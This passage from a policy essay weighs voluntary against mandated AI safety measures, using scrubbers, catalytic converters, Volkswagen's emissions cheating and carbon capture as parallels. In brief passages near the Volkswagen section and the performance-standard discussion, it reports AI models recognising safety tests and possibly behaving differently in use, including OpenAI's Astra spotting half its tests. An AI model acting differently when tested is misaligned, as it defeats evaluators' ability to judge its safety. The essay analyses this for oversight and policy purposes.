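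As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own without such rules, but would slow the wider pace of development only if the rest of the industry did too. Its core business plan relied on using AI to improve AI, and it warned that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. It also told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet it disclosed in the same prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month.

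These statements are compatible if Anthropic will accept a limited delay alone but not an open-ended one. That matches the earlier two-firm game, in which a firm adopts safety measures on its own only up to a certain cost. The actual delays suggest that this limit is higher than the "only cheap measures" claim allows, particularly for a company ahead of its competitors, but they don't suggest that companies would voluntarily accept a delay of a year or two.

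Outsiders also have trouble checking how large a sacrifice a company has made. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November start date, and the company decides for itself when it is ready to begin. The critic still believes Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's embedded staff might be able to confirm the timetable, but Anthropic has not announced that anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a record of which research projects used the new model.

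### The charge that rules would protect the leaders

Critics suspect the companies want rules that would hold back their competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only large laboratories can afford the lawyers the rules would require, so those companies would write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford tests, evaluators and a waiting period more easily than one still trying to reach the frontier. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could block a model.

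According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman thought that any way of slowing down must not let the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors, and must not look like collusion between them. He thought much of the concern about AI safety was justified, but that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control in a few companies.

Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to laboratories at or near the frontier, so most start-ups that build products on other companies' models would be exempt. This answers part of Le Pogam's objection, but it helps a company about to reach the frontier less, because that company would face the full burden of complying just as it began to threaten the leaders.

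Amodei's positions on liability and state law offer a stronger reply to the charge of self-interest. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. Complying with the new rules would not protect Anthropic from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation only to protect itself would have reason to ask for a federal law that overrides state laws and reduces its liability.

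Tech Trenches answers that Anthropic had recently promoted a different bill. A draft that Politico reported in October would have overridden some state rules. It would have let the federal government ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Soon afterwards, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the language on state law. The draft is good evidence that the company's private proposals were weaker than its later public ones. It is less clear evidence of a plan to burden competitors, because a weak law would also burden them less.

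Developers' motives for supporting delay are especially hard to distinguish. A company that waits alone lets its rivals catch up, but if the law makes every company wait equally, it keeps its place and the public still gets the extra time. A developer could want such a law whether it cared only about safety or only about its lead.

A company's actions before any law exists reveal more about its motives than its requests for regulation. Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks while Google was releasing models, which a company interested only in commercial protection had no need to do. The timing also helped Anthropic's reputation, since the essay appeared 11 days after the company's stock-market debut, and the delay was small compared with the slowdown Amodei considers useful. But a company can ask for rules and also want commercial protection, and a rule that favours it may still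 reduce the danger to everyone else.

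## What emissions controls show about costly safety technology

Devices that clean the gas from chimneys and exhaust pipes cost their owners money, while most of the benefit goes to other people who breathe the air. Two such devices, sulphur scrubbers and catalytic converters, became common in the United States only after the law pushed companies to fit them. Carbon capture, which few laws require, is still rare. This record supports the argument for mandates, but power stations are a poor model for AI developers in several respects.

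### Sulphur scrubbers

Burning coal turns the sulphur in it into sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. In the most common kind of scrubber, the wet scrubber, gas from the boiler meets a mixture of crushed limestone and water. The limestone reacts with the sulphur dioxide to form gypsum, which the power company sells or has to dump. *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) reports that wet scrubbers used to remove around 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide and that newer ones can remove 98 or 99 per cent.

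In 1976 a scrubber cost $254 per kilowatt of plant capacity, in 1997 dollars, according to *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (Rubin, Taylor and colleagues, 2004). That comes to $127 million for a 500-megawatt plant. A scrubber also uses some of the plant's own electricity. *Policy Innovation Impacts on Scrubber Electricity Usage* (Lange and Bellas, 2006) cites estimates of 0.7 to 2.3 per cent of the plant's output, worth about $2 million a year per scrubber.

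Hardly any American power company paid these costs voluntarily. London power stations had used scrubbers before the Second World War, and the US government had supported research on air pollution control since 1955. Yet American power plants had only three commercial scrubber units in 1971, according to *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005). A scrubber does not improve the electricity a company sells, and people downwind do not pay the company for cleaner air. Rubin and colleagues conclude that there are "few if any private incentives" to install such pollution controls.

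Federal rules then changed the incentives three times.

| Rule | What it required | How a plant could comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | New plants could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu (a unit of heat) of fuel | A scrubber or low-sulphur coal |
| 1979, under a 1977 law | New plants had to remove 70 to 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, depending on the coal | In effect, only a scrubber |
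| 1990 law, in force from 1995 | Plants, including old ones, needed a permit for each ton they emitted, under a national cap | A scrubber, cleaner coal or permits bought from other plants |

The 1971 rule was a performance standard, since it prescribed a result and left the method to the company. Most new plants met it by burning low-sulphur coal. The 1979 rule was close to a technology standard, because only scrubbers could remove as much sulphur dioxide as it required. According to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001), the 1977 law behind the rule was also meant to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal by making it harder for power companies to switch fuel.

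Frey (2008), in *Technology Diffusion and Environmental Regulation*, writes that before 1990 power companies adopted scrubbers mainly to comply with the federal rules for new plants. Healey (2013), in *Scaling and Cost Dynamics of Pollution Control Technologies*, reports that American scrubber capacity grew by 44 gigawatts between 1978 and 1990, and grew quickly again after another federal rule in 2005. But the 1979 rule required scrubbers only on new or substantially modified plants, which gave companies a reason to keep old, dirty plants running.

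The dates in other countries make it less likely that scrubbers spread simply because the technology had matured and governments required them once they were ready. Japan set emission limits in 1968 and was well ahead of the United States by about 1970. Germany had few scrubbers until 1983, when it required them on all large coal plants, including those already running, and then caught up very quickly. American companies could buy the same equipment but left most of their older plants without it.

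Selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the same chimneys, is an even clearer example. Japanese power plants used it from the 1970s and German ones from the mid-1980s. No American coal plant used this proven technology until 1993, well over a decade after Japan, because American limits were mild enough to meet with cheaper burners.

### Invention and cost under the rules

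American patents related to sulphur dioxide control never exceeded four a year before 1970 and never fell below 76 a year from then on. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

Taylor and colleagues compared the patents with public research spending and with the dates of the rules. Research spending explained only 4 per cent of the year-to-year variation in patents. The rules explained 39 per cent, or 64 per cent in a smaller, more carefully selected set of patents. The researchers had to judge when inventors were responding to each rule, so these percentages are less convincing than the sudden rise around 1970.

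Inventors also responded to rules that did not yet exist. Patents began to increase in 1967, when Congress considered national standards but did not adopt them, and peaked again in 1988, when many people expected a stricter law.

Costs seem to have fallen as well. Rubin and colleagues found that the cost per kilowatt of building a scrubber fell by 11 per cent each time cumulative installed capacity doubled, a percentage engineers call the learning rate. They used cost estimates from a series of engineering studies done in different years, all for the same standard plant with the same coal and the same 90 per cent removal.

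Operating costs fell faster. At 88 American plants with at least twelve years' experience, the cost of operating, maintaining and supervising scrubbers fell by 17 per cent each time the total electricity generated with them doubled. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that crews sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Companies later trained specialist operators or hired chemical engineers, who understood the reactions better than the boiler staff.

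At a learning rate of 11 per cent, halving the cost takes about six doublings of capacity, or roughly a sixtyfold increase. Capacity can grow that much quickly while a device is rare. Taylor and colleagues report that the cost of building wet scrubbers halved in about twenty years, mostly before the 1990 law, as they spread from almost nothing to about 110 gigawatts of capacity. Another halving at the same rate would take nearly 7,000 gigawatts, about three times the capacity of all the coal plants in the world today.

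The learning rate also doesn't establish what caused the fall in costs. Yeh and Rubin (2011), in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*, note that installed capacity stands in for several possible causes, including research, larger production runs and ideas from other industries. They add that the early costs of power-plant controls departed substantially from the standard curve.

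Some economists doubt that scrubbers became cheaper under the early rules. Lange and Bellas describe a study by Bellas that found no significant fall in lifetime costs up to 1992, and their own earlier study, which found a single improvement soon after the 1990 law. Both studies looked at scrubbers in service, whose differences in size, coal and age are hard to allow for. The engineering studies avoid that problem by estimating costs for a standard plant. Rubin's team checked the building costs in those studies against plants that companies had built, so the evidence for cheaper scrubbers is fairly good, though the exact rate at which costs fell is uncertain.

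Popp used data on 180 scrubbers to study what kind of improvement each set of rules had encouraged. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide they removed. Patents from the 1990s, when companies had permits to trade or were preparing to trade them, also improved removal.

The incentives explain the difference. A plant that had to remove 90 per cent gained nothing by removing 95. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1979 rule, 44 per cent removed exactly 90 per cent and only 17 per cent removed more. Under the permit system, extra removal was worth money. For a plant that would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber, raising removal from 90 to 95 per cent would free 5,000 permits, worth $500,000 a year at $100 each. Of the new scrubbers in the 1990s that were not covered by the earlier rules, 73 per cent removed at least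 95 per cent.

Emissions trading was only partly responsible for the improvement, because the best scrubbers were already removing 95 per cent of sulphur dioxide by 1989. Inventors had largely solved the technical problem under the earlier rules, and trading then gave companies a reason to buy the better equipment.

Lange and Bellas found that scrubbers used 30 to 45 per cent less electricity in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition, but found no such effect from permit trading. Companies in competitive markets could sell the electricity they saved. In regulated markets, they could recover their costs through the prices they charged, so they gained little by saving electricity.

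### Why many plants chose low-sulphur coal

In 1995, the first year of trading, about 55 per cent of the reduction in sulphur dioxide came from switching fuel, mainly to low-sulphur coal, and 45 per cent from scrubbers. Most low-sulphur coal came from remote parts of the western United States, but railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to transport, so power companies in other regions could afford it.

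Permits were also cheaper than expected. Early forecasts were for a price of $250 to $350 a ton in the first phase of trading, but it soon fell to around $100 and sometimes lower. A company had little reason to build a scrubber that cost $300 for each ton it removed if it could buy a permit for about $100.

Trading also let a company combine methods. Suppose it owns ten equal plants that each emit 4 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, and has enough permits for an average of 2.5 pounds. If it installs scrubbers that remove 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide at three plants, those plants emit only 0.2 pounds each. The other seven can then emit almost 3.5 pounds each, which requires only slightly cleaner coal. The 1979 rule would have required a scrubber at every new plant.

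Grover (2012), in *The "advancedness" of knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, examined about 16,000 compliance declarations by plant operators and interviewed nine people who had worked on the problem. He concludes that plants cut emissions mainly with older, simpler methods and that advanced pollution technology played a minor part. He also cites an estimate by Carlson and colleagues that fuel switching accounted for about 80 per cent of the fall in the cost of cutting emissions since 1985, and technical change for about 20 per cent.

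Cheaper coal served the public as well as a scrubber if it prevented the same amount of pollution, but it hurt the companies that made scrubbers. They sold fewer than they had expected and cut their research, and the market for cheaper "dry" scrubbers largely disappeared. Some state rules remained stricter than the national system, and Frey finds that plants under strict state limits were more likely to install scrubbers even after trading began.

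### Catalytic converters

A catalytic converter is a metal case in a car's exhaust system containing a honeycomb coated with platinum and similar metals. These metals speed up the reactions that turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Later "three-way" converters also break down nitrogen oxides. Lead ruins the coating, so cars with converters need unleaded petrol. A converter typically adds a few hundred dollars to the cost of a car. Much of that pays for precious metals, so the cost moves with metal prices and does not simply fall as manufacturers gain experience.

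The engineer Eugène Houdry developed catalytic converters in the 1950s. Some early ones went on forklift trucks, which often work indoors, where the owner's employees breathe the fumes. Carmakers did not fit converters to ordinary cars, whose fumes mostly reach strangers. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American manufacturers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled the case without admitting the charge.

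The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90 per cent in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars by the 1975 model year, and in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress set these limits before the industry had a way to meet them. The carmakers objected that catalytic converters were unproven and expensive, and asked for another year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused in 1972, but a federal court sent the decision back, and in 1973 the agency granted the extra year and set weaker interim limits. Most American cars of the 1975 model year still had converters.

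More extensions followed. The industry did not reach the original limits for carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel until about 1980 or 1981, and by then Congress had relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides. The carmakers were right that they could not meet the full standard on time, but wrong if they meant that it was impossible to meet. Honda had already weakened that claim by building an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter, though this was easier in a small car.

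The converter's energy penalty was also smaller than its critics might have expected. Before 1975, manufacturers had reduced emissions partly by adjusting engines in ways that wasted fuel. Once converters cleaned the exhaust, engineers could tune engines for economy again, and the 1975 models used noticeably less fuel than the 1974 models. Drivers therefore benefited from a device that the law had required to protect other people.

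### How Volkswagen passed the test

American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

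Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in Volkswagen diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than they did in laboratory tests. They published their results in 2014, and in September 2015 the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on the tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

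Volkswagen paid the fixed cost of fitting emissions equipment to its cars but avoided the per-use costs of running it fully. Doing so would have used more fuel and worn out some parts faster, or required drivers to refill a cleaning fluid more often. Customers might have noticed these costs. An inspector who checked only whether each car had the equipment would have found nothing wrong.

Cheating on emissions tests eventually cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion in fines, buybacks and settlements, far more than it could have saved. The risk of such a penalty did not prevent the fraud, presumably because the people responsible thought they would not be caught. Cars with the cheating software had been on American roads for about five years before anyone published measurements that exposed it.

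### Carbon capture

The form of carbon capture most like a scrubber passes a power plant's waste gas through a liquid that absorbs carbon dioxide. Heating the liquid releases the carbon dioxide, which the company can then compress, transport and store underground. The heating and compression take a lot of energy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2005 that a power plant with carbon capture would need 10 to 40 per cent more energy to supply the same amount of electricity, a much larger increase than a scrubber causes.

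Healey cites a 2005 estimate that capturing carbon dioxide costs $23 to $35 a ton, compared with $250 to $600 a ton for sulphur dioxide, but coal plants produce far more carbon dioxide. Healey estimates that a 500-megawatt plant produces about 3 million tonnes of it a year, so capturing it all would cost roughly $70 million to $107 million every year. Building a scrubber for a plant of the same size was a one-time cost of $127 million in 1976.

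In 2013 Healey counted four sites in the world with full carbon capture and storage, none of them a power plant. By 2025 estimates of global capture capacity ranged from roughly 50 to 65 million tonnes a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy use. Much of that capacity was at natural gas processing plants, where operators have to remove carbon dioxide anyway before they can sell the gas.

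Most carbon capture projects exist because a government or an oil company makes them worthwhile. Since 1996, Norway's tax on offshore emissions has made it cheaper to bury carbon dioxide at the Sleipner gas field than to release it. The Petra Nova project in Texas captured carbon dioxide from a coal plant and used it to force more oil out of an old field. The owners shut the project down in 2020 when the oil price collapsed, and it restarted in 2023.

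The United States offers a tax credit of up to $85 a tonne for storing captured carbon dioxide, and in July 2025 Congress extended the full rate to new projects that use the gas to produce oil. A Norwegian cement works began capturing its emissions in 2025, with the state paying much of the cost. Mandates have been weaker. In June 2025, the EPA proposed repealing a 2024 rule that would have required coal plants planning to operate long-term to capture 90 per cent of their emissions.

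In 2012, the EPA proposed limiting new power plants to 1,000 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Grover notes that a company could comfortably meet that limit by building a plant that burned natural gas. Companies could therefore use gas instead of carbon capture, as they had been able to use low-sulphur coal instead of scrubbers.

Economists had expected carbon capture to become cheaper with use. Rubin and colleagues describe a climate model that assumed a learning rate of 12 per cent, meaning that costs fall by 12 per cent each time capacity doubles, based on experience with power-plant emissions controls. In one scenario, this reduced the carbon tax needed in 2050 by 67 per cent. But at that rate, capacity would have to grow more than fortyfold from today's level, to over 2 billion tonnes a year, to halve the cost. Companies won't build that much at current costs unless somebody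 pays them or requires them to.

Carbon capture therefore fits the view that costly measures don't spread by themselves when the benefits go mainly to others. It is weaker evidence that a mandate would be enough. Governments required scrubbers and converters when the cost was bearable, but they have mostly avoided requiring carbon capture, perhaps because it is so expensive. The earlier mandates may have succeeded partly because legislators chose affordable devices.

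### How far the comparison with AI holds

The scrubber's learning rate is a poor guide to the cost of AI safety because a company has to build a scrubber at every plant but can copy software almost for free. By Anthropic's figures, the compute needed to run its misuse filter fell by about 96 per cent in a year. At the scrubber's learning rate, a cost reduction of that size would take about 27 doublings of capacity, an increase of more than a hundred million times. No law had required the filter, so safety technology can become cheaper without a mandate.

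The history of scrubbers suggests that costs fall where someone has a reason to reduce them. AI developers have a reason to make filters and monitoring cheaper, because they pay for the compute and keep any savings, as power companies in competitive markets do. They have less reason to improve protection that only outsiders would notice. Popp's result suggests that under a fixed requirement, developers may put most of their effort into meeting it more cheaply. That would be welcome if a filter already works well, but not if it misses a fifth of dangerous requests.

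AI safety work also sometimes improves the product, as it did with InstructGPT, whereas a scrubber never makes electricity more useful. The near-absence of scrubbers before 1971 is therefore weak evidence about measures that make a model more reliable. It is more relevant to misuse filters and to caution with models that a developer uses only internally. Even there, AI companies have done better than the power companies did, by voluntarily adding filters against biological misuse and by delaying Mythos. The scrubber case therefore suggests that uptake of AI safety measures will probably be incomplete, rather than close to zero.

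A more serious difference is that nobody has a common unit for the danger that AI safety measures prevent. An instrument in a chimney can record how many tons of sulphur dioxide come out, and a ton from one plant does about as much harm as a ton from another nearby. A regulator could set a standard for AI based on how often a model answers harmful questions, but a developer could meet it with a much worse product, as the Georgia Tech experiment with short refusals showed. Another developer could meet it by refusing every question about biology, just as a power station could meet an emissions standard by closing.

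The preference for low-sulphur coal has a more encouraging parallel in AI, where the cheapest way to reduce a danger may also be an old and simple one. Part of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face hack, for example, was ordinary computer security. A company that is free to choose may rely on such methods more than on advances in alignment, and the public would benefit as long as the methods worked. They are less adequate if the danger lies in what a model will do once people have given it access, just as low-sulphur coal does not reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

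The problem exposed by Volkswagen's fraud may be worse in AI. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised a test, but AI models increasingly recognise tests without being programmed to, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A developer could therefore run an honest test, report the result accurately and still release a model that behaves differently in use. Volkswagen was caught with portable instruments that measured emissions on the road, which suggests that AI models should also be tested in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory. Expensive safeguards may likewise need checking after a test to confirm that they are still running, because a customer can't see whether a developer's monitor checks every answer or only a tenth of them.

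Only a few companies build frontier models, while hundreds of power plants were candidates for scrubbers. A small group is easier to inspect, but its members can also agree to do less, as the carmakers were accused in 1969 of doing. Specialist firms sold scrubbers to any power company that wanted one, so an improvement could spread quickly. AI developers, however, mostly build their own safeguards, and the other likely users are their rivals.

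Sharing knowledge could make up for part of this. From 1973 the EPA paid for a regular conference on sulphur dioxide control, where power companies, equipment makers and researchers compared their results. In the years before the 1979 rule, only 20 per cent of the links between co-authors of conference papers connected different types of organisation, but Taylor and colleagues found that this share rose substantially afterwards. AI developers already publish some of their safety methods and models, so this lesson seems to apply well to them.

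AI also changes much faster than power stations. The scrubber took about twenty years to halve in price, and carmakers took about ten years to meet most of the requirements of a 1970 law. A frontier developer may replace its models dozens of times in ten years. A rule that prescribes one method could be out of date before it takes effect and could discourage better methods. After the 1979 rule made scrubbers almost compulsory at new plants, inventors largely stopped working on ways to remove sulphur from coal before burning it. But inventors responded to the prospect of sulphur rules within about a year, and software developers could probably respond faster.

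The comparison with scrubbers is weakest on foreign competition. An American power company that had to install a scrubber did not lose its customers to a German one. Carmakers had foreign rivals, but every car sold in the United States had to meet American limits. A country can apply the same principle to AI models sold within its borders, but not easily to open weights that people download or to a system that a foreign developer uses only internally.

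Japan and Germany required power companies to cut sulphur dioxide without waiting for a treaty, because many of the people who would breathe cleaner air were their own citizens. Carbon dioxide is a closer match for AI. It does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and each country bears only part of the harm from its own emissions, which is one reason national rules for carbon capture are so scarce. The harm from AI probably falls between the two cases. A worldwide catastrophe would resemble the carbon problem, but a developer's accident or a criminal's misuse of its model may well do most of its damage at home.

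## Mandates and other ways to secure uptake

Measures other than a legal mandate could also lead developers to adopt a worthwhile safety measure they now skip. They skip it because it costs them more than they gain, so anything that closes that gap could lead them to adopt it. In the earlier example, a $10 million test saves the developer $4 million and everyone else $20 million, so the developer's gap is $6 million. The table shows what each policy would need to do to close it.

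| Policy | What would make the developer run the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technology standard | An expected penalty above $6 million for skipping this test | The rule may outlast the method |
| Performance standard | An expected penalty above $6 million for missing a safety target that requires the test | Someone has to measure the result |
| Liability | Compensation payments that return over 30% of the benefit to others | Victims may fail to prove their case, and the developer may be too optimistic or unable to pay |
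| Disclosure | Reactions from customers, investors or staff worth over $6 million | Most readers can't judge the risk or don't bear it |
| Procurement | A public contract that brings over $6 million in extra profit | Governments buy only part of what developers sell |
| Subsidy | A payment of over 60% of the test's cost | It also pays for work that developers would have done anyway |
| Industry agreement | A penalty from other firms that outweighs the gain from cheating | Antitrust law, and cheating that nobody notices |

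The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine for skipping the test has to exceed $24 million.

An industry agreement works for a narrower range of costs than the other policies. In the two-firm game, neither firm would sign an agreement to adopt a measure that costs more than 16, even though society would benefit from a measure costing up to 46.

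A technology standard might require every frontier developer to run a classifier on questions about biology. A performance standard might instead limit how often expert attackers can extract instructions for a weapon, but it relies on a test that predicts how the model will behave in use. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A regulator would have had the same trouble measuring Astra's safety, but it could have blocked the release until OpenAI produced better evidence.

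### Why making developers pay for harm may not be enough

Economists usually recommend charging a firm for the damage it does to others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study what happens when firms bear only part of that damage. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come.

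A sector should switch to a new technology once the yearly gain from switching exceeds the yearly expected loss. Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and grows by 1 per cent, while the new one produces 110 and grows by 2 per cent. A disaster would cause yearly damage worth twice the new technology's output. If one happened, a sector that couldn't switch back would give up old output worth 2,000 and suffer a net loss worth 2,750, at a discount rate of 6 per cent.

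If the chance of an irreversible disaster is 0.5 per cent a year, the expected loss is 0.005 × 4,750, or about 24 a year, against a gain of 10, so the sector should wait. The wait is about five years if the technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, disaster would strike at a rate of 10 per cent a year if it is dangerous, and half of the sectors would get stuck. But a firm that bears only a fifth of the damage expects to lose less than 2 a year, so it switches at once.

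Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. More capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when the long-run benefits are very large. A tax could align firms' choices with the public interest, but generally only if the rate were set separately for each sector. Governments that can't do this may do better to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. That supports strict rules for a few uses, such as biology and hacking, over uniform rules for all AI. But they assume that people learn about the danger simply by waiting, and a delay would be less useful if people learned mainly from use.

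Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* why full liability may not solve the problem, even though it makes the developer bear all the damage. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $100 million to its developer, which expects the model to do $60 million of harm, while society expects $150 million. Under full liability, the developer still expects to make $40 million, so it releases the model.

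The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, using society's estimate. This can correct the decision about full release, but it may lead the developer to experiment too much on the public beforehand. The regulator also can't see what the developer believes, which makes it hard to set the right charge.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. First, the regulator either approves the model or requires a trial with a set number of users. After the trial, it permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's regulator set up a "sandbox" for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed.

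The case for this scheme depends on the trial revealing the harm and the developer being able to reverse the release. Either condition may fail in AI, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a trial, and a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The theory also includes only one developer, so it leaves out competitive pressure, which would probably make liability even less effective.

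### Paying developers to be safer

Arbel proposes tax credits and other rewards, which avoid a confrontation with developers. The model for the tax credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged American drug companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected. Like frontier developers, those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on.

The original orphan drug credit covered half the cost of clinical tests. At that rate, the $10 million safety test would still cost the developer $5 million, more than the $4 million it gains. A credit of slightly over 60 per cent would make the test worthwhile for the developer, and the public would get a $20 million benefit for a little over $6 million. The same credit would be wasted on a test that the developer already intended to run.

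Arbel thinks the most serious objection is that safety work is hard to tell from ordinary product development. Part of Arbel's reply is that companies already have every reason to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make little sense. But a company wouldn't need a scheme. It could honestly claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway, because training like InstructGPT's improves both safety and the product.

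Arbel also suggests a tax credit, perhaps 10 per cent, for customers who buy certified AI services. A certified developer could then raise its price by 11 per cent without its customers paying more. The increase would cover the 5 per cent overhead of the cheaper filter in the earlier example, but not the 23 per cent of the original one. On sales equal to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the credit would cost taxpayers about $1.7 billion a quarter. Foreign developers could earn certification too, so the credit could influence companies that American regulators can't easily reach.

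The American government could also favour safer developers when it awards contracts, or honour them publicly. Arbel notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industry averages. Because the programme admits only workplaces with good records, much of that difference probably existed before they joined.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for the compute used in the riskiest training runs. A developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. If permits cost $1 million each and a run required 80 from a careful developer but 150 from a careless one, good safeguards would save the developer $70 million. Christoph admits that compute isn't the same as harm and that developers might split a run to stay under the limit. Independent evaluators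 would also have to decide how many permits each developer needs, so the scheme would depend on the same imperfect safety tests that a performance standard does.

Mandates may now be easier to enact than when Arbel proposed these rewards. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that the Democrats' large gains in the November elections could renew efforts to pass AI safety rules, though President Trump opposes broad restrictions.

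### Agreements between companies

The American chemical industry tried a voluntary agreement after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Its trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required all members to take part. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. In its early years, the programme had no effective penalty for those that broke the codes.

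*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. It used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and estimated how much each plant would normally emit for its size and type of business. Members' plants were dirtier than others to begin with. They did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

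The plants reported their own emissions, so members would look worse if they reported more honestly than non-members. Companies also chose whether to belong to the association, which makes it hard to isolate the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for that choice in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

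The same two economists found a better result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), where they estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of more than two-thirds. The difference makes sense if companies follow a code where it serves their own interests. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment and kill its staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

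An AI agreement with real penalties might do better, as in Han and colleagues' simulations, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including plain limits on output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

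A promise by rival developers to slow down could count as a limit on output under antitrust law. If a court saw it that way, Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would probably not save it. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would stand a better chance, but it would not include a commitment to slow down. A federal law on joint research offers only partial protection.

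The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978. A society of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

Amodei has suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". In a 1969 case, the government accused carmakers of jointly holding back pollution controls, which is a good reason to be suspicious. An exemption limited to published safety measures, with a government official present at the talks, would be harder to abuse than a general one.

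Legislation avoids most of this difficulty. If a law orders each developer to wait, the developers don't need to agree on anything, and antitrust law generally allows them to lobby for such a law together. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a middle course modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, supervised by a federal agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them. Unlike the early Responsible Care programme, it has government authority behind it.

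### What the law requires in December 2026

Developers already have some binding duties.

| Law | Developers with the main duties | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
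| California's SB 53 | Those with models trained on over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report at release, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

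None of these laws sets a measurable level of safety. The European law comes closest, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the law doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, and the code of practice that companies can use to show compliance lets each company set its own criteria.

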